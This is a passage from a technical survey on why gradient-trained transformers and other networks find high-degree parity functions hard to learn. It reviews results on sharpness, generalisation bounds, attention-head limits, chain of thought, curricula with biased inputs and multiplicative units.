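| full parity | $d$ | 1 | 0.050 |
| majority | about $0.8\sqrt d$ | 0 | 0.0018 |
| first bit | 1 | 0 | 0.00006 |
| mean of all bits | $1/d$ | 0 | −0.00002 |

At around 30 bits, the sharpness for parity was already close to 1.

Another experiment supports the idea that, among functions that fit the training data, training favours insensitive ones because their minima are flatter. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by random functions, and recorded the labels the transformers predicted for the rest. The functions completed this way were less sensitive than the original random functions. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 labels of each function, and the minima were flatter for the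 completed functions than for the originals.

### Does sharpness make training slow?

Hahn and Rofin don't prove that a narrow minimum prevents training from learning parity. They list as a limitation that their theorems describe the loss landscape and not the training dynamics. Gradient descent can have trouble settling in a very narrow minimum because a large step jumps across it, but a long slope can still lead towards that minimum. Whether training finds the slope depends on the gradients far from the solution, which the theorems don't cover.

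Hahn and Rofin's experiments also don't show whether sharpness explains why training fails. The transformers reached sharp minima for the full parity at lengths up to 30, so sharpness doesn't make success impossible. But Hahn and Rofin discarded every run that failed to converge, so sharpness can't be compared with the failure rate. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, but the measurements don't show what had delayed training until then.

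Ranking parities by sharpness also gives a different order from ranking them by the gradient bounds. When the degree stays fixed as the input grows, $k/d$ tends to zero and the theorem predicts no difficulty. Yet gradient descent from ordinary starting weights falls far short of learning a 10-bit parity on 100 bits. Among high degrees, the sharpness bound is largest for the full parity, whereas the number of candidate supports is largest at $k = d/2$ and falls to one at $k = d$.

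### A bound based on flat solutions

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses sharpness to bound the error on new inputs. Each target function is a sum of $\omega$ parities of the same degree $k$, with positive coefficients, where $\omega$ is at most the number of input bits. Each parity takes the values 0 and 1.

They start by constructing a transformer that computes the target. Its first attention layer averages the bits in each parity's support. A small network with $4(k+1)$ hidden units turns that average into 0 or 1, and a second attention layer adds up the results. Between an average of 0 and an average of 1, the output has to switch $k$ times, so a higher degree calls for steeper slopes. Sharpness here means the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions, which for this construction is at most $2G$, with

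$$G = 4 + 4\omega\,(2 + k + 32k^2 + 32k^3) .$$

The bound is therefore proportional to the number of parities and to the cube of their degree. For a single parity, it rises from about 3,100 at degree 2 to 2.2 million at degree 20.

*PAC-Bayes* theory turns this into a statement about new inputs. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of a trained network. If the noisy network still fits the training data and the weights are not too large, it must also do well on new inputs. With probability $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, its average squared error is at most

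$$\sigma^2\Big(G + \frac{P}{2}\Big) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\Big(\frac{L}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac1\delta\Big)} .$$

$L$ bounds the squared length of the weights in the construction and also grows as $k^3$. $P$ accounts for the change in curvature as the weights move, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between inputs. More noise makes the curvature term larger and the weight term smaller, so Lintilhac and Shaikh choose the best $\sigma$ for each case.

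The theorem assumes that the trained network fits its training data exactly and that its sharpness and weights are no larger than those of the network the paper constructs. The paper tested this assumption on 20-bit inputs with 8,192 examples and degrees from 1 to 5. The trained networks had weights and sharpness roughly a hundred times smaller than the constructed network's. However, degree 5 was the highest at which training converged, and when a degree-5 run failed, the target was replaced with another. The test therefore covers only networks whose training converged, and achieving convergence is what makes high-degree parity hard.

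How strong the bound is depends heavily on $P$. For a sum of ten 2-bit parities on 20 bits, the fully analytic version becomes informative only at about 2 billion examples, far more than the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore also give a *semi-analytic* version, which uses a value of $P$ measured on their construction, and report that it is informative at 8,192 examples.

Their published formula doesn't support this. With their settings and $P$ left out, it gives a bound of about 1.19 at 8,192 examples. Always guessing the target's mean gives a squared error of at most 0.25 if the coefficients are scaled as in the proof, or 1 if the target has variance 1. Even at a million examples, their semi-analytic figure is 0.327, though this is better than the 1.01 they calculate from an older bound based only on the size of the weights. They also use $\Sigma = 0.01$, the lowest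 value they measured, and $\Sigma = 0.1$ would make the bound without $P$ more than four times as large.

The measured gap between training and test error rose faster than linearly with the degree, and more steeply for sums of more parities. In that respect, it behaved as predicted.

### From a cubic bound to an exponential claim

Lintilhac and Shaikh also state that their error bound for the full parity grows exponentially with input length when a transformer answers in a single pass. This seems to conflict with a bound whose terms grow only as powers of the degree.

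The two statements concern different quantities. For the exponential claim, they fix the loss at a failing level and solve the PAC-Bayes inequality for $\delta$, which gives

$$4 \exp\Big(-\frac{m}{8\Sigma^2} + \frac{m\sigma^2}{4\Sigma^2}(2G + P) + \frac{L}{2\sigma^2}\Big) .$$

$G$ and $L$ are now in the exponent. If the number of examples and the noise level stay fixed while the length grows, the bound grows at least exponentially. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative beyond some length.

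If the number of examples may grow too, the number needed to push the bound below a fixed level is polynomial. It grows roughly as $k^6$ when $P is left out and $\sigma$ is chosen optimally. To get below 0.25, the loss of always answering one half, the formula requires about 22,000 examples for a 2-bit parity on 20 bits, 6 billion for the full parity on 20 bits, and about 60 times as many, 380 billion, for the full parity on 40 bits. These figures are extremely pessimistic, since a few dozen random examples are enough to identify any parity on 20 bits.

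The derivation has other weaknesses. In the PAC-Bayes theorem, $\delta$ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set, but Lintilhac and Shaikh later treat it as the chance of a wrong answer. One of the inequalities is also reversed in the main text, though it is correct in the appendix. And since the result is an upper bound, its growth doesn't show that the true error grows. Their comparison with chain of thought, where the corresponding bound grows only linearly, has the same limitation.

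The bound hardly depends on the number of irrelevant bits. Apart from $P$, the input length enters only through $\log^2 d$, so a 10-bit parity needs nearly the same number of examples on 1,000 bits as on 100. Statistical query learners need resources that grow roughly as $d^{10}$ for the same problem. These results are consistent because the theorem assumes a network that already fits the data with a flat solution, and finding that network is the hard part.

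### What a single attention layer can't compute

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no transformer with one attention layer and a fixed size can compute the full parity at every input length, however long it trains. At the position that produces the answer, each attention head outputs ratios of linear functions of the bits. The rest of the network performs a fixed calculation on these ratios, so the answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of bounded degree. Kane (2014) proved that the average sensitivity of such a function on $d$ bits is at most $\sqrt d$ times a power of $\log d$, which for large $d$ is less than parity's average sensitivity of $d$.

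*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) finds that a simpler model, with one attention layer and no further nonlinear layer, needs exactly $k$ heads to compute the parity of $k$ bits. Greater width or numerical precision doesn't reduce that number.

Their proof uses orthogonality again. With $h$ heads, the answer is the sign of

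$$\sum_{j=1}^{h} \frac{s_j(x)}{q_j(x)} ,$$

where each $s_j$ and each positive $q_j$ is a sum of terms that depend on at most one bit each. Multiplying by all the denominators leaves the sign unchanged and gives a polynomial in which every term is a product of $h$ factors. No term can involve more than $h$ bits, so none correlates with a parity of $h + 1$ bits. But a function whose sign always matched the parity would have a positive correlation with it. In the other direction, $k$ heads are enough if head $j$ contributes a fraction of the form $(\alpha_j + \beta_j c)/(c + j)$, where $c$ is the number of ones. Suitable coefficients make the sum change sign each time $c$ increases by one.

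Neither result rules out a single layer at a fixed length if the rest of the network can grow. One head can average the relevant bits, and a ReLU layer with about $k$ units can then compute the zigzag function that maps this average to the bits' parity. Lintilhac and Shaikh's construction uses the same idea.

With more layers, a transformer of fixed size can compute parity for inputs of any length. Chiang and Cholak's transformer has two layers, but its position information depends on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer version that avoids this dependence, uses ordinary softmax attention and needs no layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin's two-layer transformers learned the parity of all the input bits for inputs of up to 30 bits.

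Paren's transformer didn't lack expressive power on 18 bits either, since ten times as many steps took it from chance to perfect accuracy.

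## Interventions that make high-degree parity learnable

Paren's transformer learned parity on 9 relevant bits out of 18 when it was trained for ten times as many steps. At 25 out of 50, there are 126 trillion candidate supports and no practical number of steps is likely to help, so researchers change the targets, the inputs or the architecture instead. The results of these changes also test the explanation in the earlier sections, that gradient descent fails because a parity does not correlate with any simpler function. If that is right, an intervention should work when it provides a training signal that depends on only one or two unknown bits, and fail when it only adds computation.

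### An 8-bit parity in seven two-bit steps

Suppose 8 of 100 input bits are relevant, and number them 1 to 8. Seven multiplications of two signs give their parity:

$$s_1 = x_1x_2, \quad s_2 = x_3x_4, \quad s_3 = x_5x_6, \quad s_4 = x_7x_8,$$

$$s_5 = s_1s_2, \quad s_6 = s_3s_4, \quad s_7 = s_5s_6 .$$

If the relevant bits are $(-,+,-,-,+,+,-,+)$, multiplying them in pairs gives $-,+,+,-$, multiplying those in pairs gives $-,-$, and multiplying the last two gives the parity, $+$. Suppose we append all seven products to the input and train a network to predict each one from everything before it. Every target is then a 2-bit parity, including the full parity $s_7$. If the number of examples needed scales as $d^{k-1}$, with the constant set to 1 and $d = 100$, learning the 8-bit parity on its own takes $10^{14}$ examples, while a 2-bit parity takes about 100. Each example also trains all seven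 steps at once.

The network has to be able to read the earlier results. Otherwise, it must compute $s_5$ as a parity of four input bits and $s_7$ as a parity of eight. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results (*teacher forcing*), but at test time it has to use its own.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that supplying intermediate results lets a simple recurrent network learn a parity of $d/2$ hidden bits. Their bound on the number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of symbols each target depends on, but only polynomially with sequence length. With the intermediate results, each target depends on two symbols, and SGD reaches error $\epsilon$ in roughly $(d/\epsilon)^2$ steps. Without them, the target depends on $d/2$ symbols, and the SQ-type bounds imply that full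 gradient descent needs exponentially many steps.

Mistakes at test time lower accuracy only slightly. The final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. A parity of 128 bits takes 127 steps, so if each step fails once in 10,000 cases, the answer is wrong at most 1.3 percent of the time.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. The transformers learned the task easily when trained with the intermediate results, but without them, a transformer had learned nothing about the parity of 16 bits in a 32-bit input after more than two million steps.

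Writing these training sequences requires knowing the support, because $s_1$ is already a product of two relevant bits. The network is not given the support, so it still has to find the right pair among 4,950 candidates. This search takes little compute because the right pair produces a signal that can be detected without first finding the other relevant bits.

### How attention finds the two bits

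In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. When its attention layer averages two signs, the result is $\pm 1$ if they agree and 0 if they differ. A fixed function $\phi$ with $\phi(\pm 1) = 1$ and $\phi(0) = -1$ turns that average into the product of the two signs, so the model only has to learn which two positions to attend to.

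The gradient identifies them. At the start, attention is uniform, so the layer computes the mean $z$ of all the visible bits. Near zero, $\phi(z)$ is about $-1 + cz^2$ for some constant $c$. If the target is $x_ax_b$, a gradient step raises the attention weight on position $j$ in proportion to

$$\frac{2c}{d^2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\big[x_a x_b\, x_i x_j\big] .$$

For $j = a$, the term with $i = b$ equals 1 and every other term averages to zero. The same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. For any other position, the whole sum is zero. The two correct positions therefore differ from the others by $2c/d^2$, and somewhat more than $d^2$ examples are enough to measure this difference, whatever the degree of the full parity.

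Kim and Suzuki also prove a negative result for degrees proportional to $d$. If a network is trained using only the final label, and its gradients contain polynomially small adversarial errors, its squared error is still close to 1 after a polynomial number of steps. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

### Folding the steps back into one pass

The trained network in these results writes a *chain of thought*, the sequence of intermediate results before its answer, so it isn't doing the same job as a network that must answer at once. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* by training a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers in $\log_2 k$ stages and gradually removing the chain.

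For 16 relevant bits, the chain has 15 results in levels of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first stage shows all of them. The second replaces the 8 lowest results with zeros, so the network must compute them internally. The third also replaces the next 4, and the last also replaces the next 2, leaving only the input bits. Each stage trains one layer on a 2-bit problem, because the layers below already compute its operands. An earlier method removed the results one at a time and would need 15 stages.

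The theorem holds for large $d$ under fairly restrictive conditions:

- The degree is a power of two and grows in proportion to $d$.
- Every stage consists of a single gradient step on a fresh batch of at least $d^{2+\epsilon}$ examples, for some $\epsilon > 0$, with a very large learning rate.
- After each step, the training procedure rounds all attention weights to whole numbers, which keeps finished layers from drifting.
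- Fixed gates decide which layer updates which level of the tree, and a special mask lets each position attend only to lower levels.

The gates and the mask encode the shape of the tree but not which input bits belong to it. The intermediate labels supply that information, so the teacher must again know the support.

In a test with 30 input bits and 16 relevant ones, a four-layer version of this transformer reached 100 percent accuracy without seeing any intermediate results. The loss jumped each time another level of these results was removed, then quickly fell back. By the end, each layer attended almost entirely to the two operands of each product. This is strong evidence that the barrier is finding the solution, because the final network computes a 16-bit parity in a single pass and had easier versions of the task only during training.

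### Labels or extra computation?

Writing a chain of intermediate results gives a transformer more labels to learn from and more computation before it answers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained four-layer transformers on the full parity of 8 to 256 bits, with a batch size of 256, for 6,000 to 16,000 steps. Their chain lists the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on.

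| training target | 8 bits | longer inputs, up to 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| written chain, then the answer | 100 | 100 |
| filler symbols, then the answer | 66 | 50 |
| answer only | 66 | 50 |

A fourth group of networks wrote no chain but was trained to predict the running product at every input position. Their accuracy was at least 99.7 percent in 15 of 18 runs and 50 percent in the other three. The extra labels therefore matter, and extra computation alone does not help. The running products form a staircase in which each target includes one more bit than the one before.

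The blank positions in Huang and colleagues' transformer are also a kind of filler, but they hold useful intermediate results because the layers had already learned to produce them during training with a visible chain.

The answer-only figures can improve with larger batches. With batches four times as large, Hahn and Rofin's transformers sometimes learned full parities of up to 30 bits from the answer alone. Longer training didn't obviously help in a related task, multiplying permutations. The sign of the product is a parity of the signs of its factors, and networks trained only on the final answer didn't learn this sign for 16 to 64 factors, even after 120,000 steps.

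### Language models with and without written steps

He and colleagues also gave parity problems to Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. The prompt described a coin that someone flips or leaves alone at each step, and the model had to name the final side. In one condition, the model answered after a chain of up to 2,048 tokens. In the other, the researchers replaced each token in the finished chain with a neutral filler token and then forced an answer. Each entry below gives the accuracy in percent on 200 problems, with the chain and with filler.

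| model | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 58 / 46 | 76 / 49 | 81 / 47 | 70 / 49 |
| 8 billion | 47 / 46 | 49 / 49 | 47 / 47 | 56 / 49 |
| 14 billion | 99 / 46 | 95 / 49 | 93 / 47 | 51 / 49 |
| 32 billion | 64 / 56 | 73 / 51 | 72 / 44 | 91 / 48 |

With filler, no model clearly beat guessing, even with four steps. Four bits have only 16 settings, and much smaller networks learn that parity directly, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure. These models seem to have learned to compute parity step by step and to rely on the chain to do so. He and colleagues had expected filler to do little harm on some other tasks that a single pass can solve, but the models fell back to guessing on those too.

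The results with chain of thought are hard to interpret. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with model size, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better on 16 steps than on 4. Sampling error is about 3.5 points, too small to explain this. The 2,048-token limit may have cut some chains short. The experiment also measures only test-time performance, not how many examples the models would need to learn a hidden parity.

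### Rare demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Worked solutions are sometimes available for only a few examples. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on the full parity of 50 bits. A share $p$ of the training sequences listed all the running products before the answer, while the rest gave the answer immediately. Training used next-token prediction on 256 fresh sequences per step for 50,000 steps.

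With $p = 0.75$, the network soon learned to answer correctly. With $p = 0.25$, it still answered immediately and was right half the time after more than ten million sequences. In tests with 25 bits, the transition between these outcomes occurred at about $p = 1/3$.

The threshold arises because these tests used *greedy decoding*, in which the network always outputs the most probable next token. Long sequences start with $x_1$. Short ones contain only the parity, and a network that can't compute the parity gives each sign a probability of one half. After writing $x_1$, the network could therefore be in a long sequence, with probability proportional to $p$, or at the end of a short one, with probability proportional to $(1-p)/2$. It continues if $p > (1-p)/2$, that is, if $p > 1/3$.

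Below the threshold, the network has learned the long method but doesn't use it under greedy decoding. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled outputs instead, the network wrote long answers with probability $p$. The long answers were correct and the others were right half the time, which gives an accuracy of $(1+p)/2$, or 62.5 percent for $p = 0.25$.

Reinforcement learning makes the long answers more common. In the simplest of the three algorithms tested, the network generates answers and then trains on the correct ones. Nearly all long answers survive this filter and only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double:

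$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2p}{1-p} .$$

If the share of long answers starts at 25 percent, it rises to 40 percent after one round, which is above the threshold. If it starts at 0.1 percent, passing the threshold takes nine rounds. In the experiments with $p = 0.25$, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100 percent almost at once, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. One of the algorithms became unstable at high sampling temperatures when the reward depended only on the final answer. Training could also fail if reinforcement learning started too early, even though the answers got longer.

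Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model made of linear predictors, the combined method takes polynomial time if long demonstrations aren't exponentially rare. Next-token prediction eventually succeeded on its own with only 11 or 12 bits.

The rare demonstrations supply the low-degree targets here, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the method the network has already learned from them, rather than discovering the parity itself. Without long demonstrations, the network would guess correctly half the time whichever bits the parity depended on, so rewarding its correct one-token answers would amount to training on the parity label again. The demonstrations list the bits in order, and the network doesn't have to work out which bits matter, because they all do.

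### Revealing part of a solution

Intermediate steps can also be too hard to learn from a small dataset. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, designed a task called *chain-of-parities* to show this. The input is a string of $L$ signs $x_1, \dots, x_L$. At each step the model writes a sign $y_i$ of its own choice, followed by

$$z_i = z_{i-1}\, x_i\, y_i, \qquad z_0 = 1 .$$

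After the first step, every $z_i$ is a 3-bit parity of the signs before it. With $L = 16$, a model that guesses produces a fully correct solution once in 65,536 attempts.

The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, and 1,024 worked examples. Supervised training taught the model the format but not the rule. Standard reinforcement learning then stalled at a reward of 0.1, the reward for having the right number of bits, because correct solutions were too rare to learn from.

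Amani and colleagues instead reveal the beginning of a worked solution and let the model finish it. When only the last step is missing, a guess succeeds half the time. The method adjusts how much it reveals for each training example separately, showing less after the model succeeds and more after it fails. The model learned the whole task in under 700 iterations. A non-adaptive method that cut the solutions at all positions had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

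Amani and colleagues argue that revealing the prefix lowers the degree, though they present this argument as a simplification. The model tries both values of $y_i$ after the same prefix and learns from the reward that flipping $y_i$ flips the correct $z_i$, which leaves only two unknown factors. At the last step, 47 signs are visible. With constants set to 1, the $d^{k-1}$ rate gives about 2,200 examples for a 3-bit parity and 47 for a 2-bit one, and 1,024 falls between them. More frequent rewards would help even if the degree stayed the same, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

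The method requires complete solutions for the training examples and a way to check new ones. Writing those solutions requires knowing the rule, so the method also assumes a teacher who knows the support.

### Unbalanced bits

Changing the inputs can help even if nobody knows the support. Suppose the bits are still independent but each has mean $m$ instead of zero. Multiplying the label by bit $i$ again removes that bit from the product or adds it, so the covariance of bit $i$ with the label is

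$$\mathbb{E}[x_i\chi_S] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_S] = \begin{cases} m^{k-1} - m^{k+1} = m^{k-1}(1 - m^2) & \text{if } i \in S, \\ m^{k+1} - m \cdot m^k = 0 & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

Each relevant bit now has a signal of its own.

| mean of each bit | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.0015 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
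| 0.95 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| 0.998 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.0038 |

The best mean satisfies $m^2 = (k-1)/(k+1)$, and the covariance at that mean is about $0.74/k$, regardless of $d$. For a 10-bit parity, a few hundred examples are enough to detect this covariance in any one bit, whereas uniform inputs on 101 bits require around $2 \times 10^{14}$. A moderate bias is much less useful at high degree because $m^{k-1}$ still shrinks exponentially with $k$.

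Daniely and Malach proved in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) that a two-layer network can learn sparse parities under a non-uniform input distribution. According to Cornacchia and Mossel's *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), the relevant bits in that distribution are correlated with each other and the irrelevant bits are uniform. Generating such inputs requires knowing which bits are relevant, and those bits can be identified from the inputs alone. When all bits share a common bias instead, identifying the relevant ones requires labels.

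### From biased to uniform inputs

A network trained only on biased inputs fails on uniform ones. With 100 bits and a mean of 0.95 per bit, a typical string has two or three bits equal to $-1$, while a uniform string has about 50. Many functions agree with the parity on the biased strings. For example, a linear function matches the full parity when at most one bit is $-1$. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore use a curriculum that starts with biased inputs and switches to uniform ones once the network has found the support. The network then learns the rule on the uniform inputs.

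They prove that for any even $k$, a two-layer ReLU network can do this in time polynomial in $d$ and $k$, with total computation growing as $d^3k^8$ up to logarithmic factors. That result uses a *covariance loss*, which subtracts the average label and the average output before comparing them. With the more common hinge loss, their bound is $d^{19}$ for even $d$ and even $k$ up to $d/2$. Both theorems assume specially chosen starting weights and learning rates, and that the two layers are trained one after the other. In both bounds the exponent of $d$ does not depend on $k$, unlike the exponent for learning from uniform inputs with noisy gradients.

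The main experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on a 20-bit parity over 100 bits, using the squared loss and ordinary SGD. When training began on input bits with a mean of 0.95, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Without the curriculum, it was still at chance after 25,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at one half during the biased phase and fell quickly after the switch to uniform training inputs. When the bias shrank gradually instead, the error also fell gradually.

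In another experiment, Cornacchia and Mossel varied the starting bias for a 10-bit parity. Training took more than 100,000 iterations both when the mean was close to zero and when it was $\pm 0.998$. The covariance formula explains both failures. At a mean of 0.998, about nine strings in ten contain only $+1$ bits, and those examples provide no information about the support.

A curriculum with a few fixed levels of bias can fail if the target rule changes with the number of $+1$ bits in the input. Cornacchia and Mossel prove this for targets that equal one parity on strings with few $+1$ bits and a different parity on the rest. For any fixed number of curriculum phases, noisy gradient descent run for polynomial time stays near chance on some such target, provided the second parity, which applies to uniformly random strings, has a degree that grows with $d$. They conjecture that changing the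 bias continuously would solve the problem.

The curriculum requires labels for inputs drawn from any chosen distribution, but it doesn't require knowing which input bits determine the parity. Such labels are often unavailable when the dataset already exists.

### Sorting an existing dataset

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, apply the same idea to a fixed dataset. Most of its inputs are drawn uniformly, but a small share $\rho$ are biased towards $+1$. They count the $-1$ bits in each input, train the network first on the inputs with few of them, and then train it on the whole dataset. They can sort the data this way without knowing the parity's support.

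Biased examples have little influence in an unsorted batch, where the gap between a relevant and an irrelevant bit shrinks to $\rho(m^{k-1} - m^{k+1})$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the gap is a hundredth of what it is among the biased examples alone, so detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many examples.

They prove a separation when the fraction $\rho$ of biased inputs is of order $d^{-3-\delta}$, with $\delta > 0$, and the parity has a fixed degree of at least 6. With the curriculum, a two-layer network learns the parity in about $d$ steps, whereas without it, any fully connected network with about $d$ weights needs at least about $d^{1+\delta}$ steps of noisy SGD. This gap is modest compared with the one between polynomial and exponential time. It is also a gap in steps, not data, since a dataset with so few biased inputs needs more than $d^3$ examples to contain even one.

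The experiments used ordinary SGD on a network with four hidden layers and parities on 100 bits. With 1 percent of the inputs biased to a mean of 0.98, the network learned every degree tested from 100,000 examples when trained with the curriculum, while standard training needed more data as the degree rose. For a 5-bit parity, the curriculum saved the most data when the fraction of biased inputs was $\rho = 0.01$. When half the inputs were biased, sorting them increased the number of training steps, probably because an unsorted batch already contained a strong signal.

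Sorting helped less when the target was a sum of products. For $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 + \frac12 x_6 \cdots x_{11}$, it sped up learning of the 5-bit product but not the 6-bit one. Abbe and colleagues suggest that the method mostly helps with the lowest-degree term.

### Recurrent state

A recurrent network carries a state from each input symbol to the next. To compute the full parity, it needs only a two-valued state, and every step applies the same 2-bit rule, which multiplies the state by the new bit.

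A toy recurrence shows how sharing this rule can help. Let $h_0 = 1$ and

$$h_t = h_{t-1}\,(a + b\,x_t),$$

with the same two weights $a$ and $b$ at every position. Because the bits are independent, the correlation of the final state $h_d$ with the full parity is exactly $b^d$. At $b = 0.5$, this is 0.25 for two bits but about $10^{-15}$ for 50, so training directly on long strings gives almost no signal. If training on two-bit strings first brings $b$ to 1 and $a$ to 0, the recurrence computes the parity at every length. The recurrent state therefore allows an easy problem to stand in for a hard one, but short strings or intermediate labels still have to provide the signal.

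A chain of thought gives a transformer a state of this kind, because the model reads its own earlier outputs. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) uses this with an easier task called *even pairs*, in which the model decides whether the number of places where neighbouring symbols differ is even. This holds exactly when the first and last symbols match, so in sign notation the label is the product of those two bits. A one-layer transformer trained only on even pairs can compute the full parity when applied repeatedly, without further training. Each round adds the model's answer to the end of the string and removes the first symbol, so the next answer includes one more bit in the product. The paper also proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer directly on parity when the training data include the chain of thought.

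A recurrent network applies the same rule at every position. When the support is hidden, the network must multiply at some positions and skip others, and a rule learned on short strings doesn't specify which. Accordingly, LSTMs, which are recurrent, had no advantage over transformers on Peters and colleagues' noise-free sparse parity task.

### Multiplicative units

Ordinary units add up their inputs and have to build products indirectly. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, use units that multiply pairs of inputs:

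$$y_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,x_i + \sum_{i \le j} v_{kij}\,x_i x_j .$$

The network has no other nonlinearity, so it computes a polynomial, and each such layer at most doubles the degree. Two layers can reach degree 4, and four can reach degree 16. To reduce the number of trained parameters, only part of what determines the pair weights $v_{kij}$ is trained, and the rest is left at random values.

Networks with 128 units per hidden layer, tested on full parities of up to 17 bits, were perfect up to about the degree that their depth allows and dropped to chance above it. They dropped because a polynomial of lower degree than the parity has zero correlation with it. Since the training loss is convex in the network's output, no such polynomial has a lower loss than an output of zero for every input. ReLU networks with 10 or 16 hidden units failed at degrees below the highest they could represent.

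This comparison favours the multiplicative networks, which were about ten times as wide. Peri and colleagues found that the wider of the two ReLU networks did better, but they didn't test a ReLU network with 128 units. All networks trained on every possible input, so the results show whether training can fit the parity, not whether a network can learn it from a sample.

The designer of a multiplicative network builds in products of inputs and limits their degree through the depth, but neither choice identifies which bits the parity depends on. Multiplication also doesn't guarantee a usable gradient. Furman and colleagues' tree tensor networks multiply their inputs, yet their loss is almost flat near one point. For a random 25-bit parity on 50 uniform bits, the gradient bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still limits recurrent and multiplicative networks unless their derivatives are enormous.
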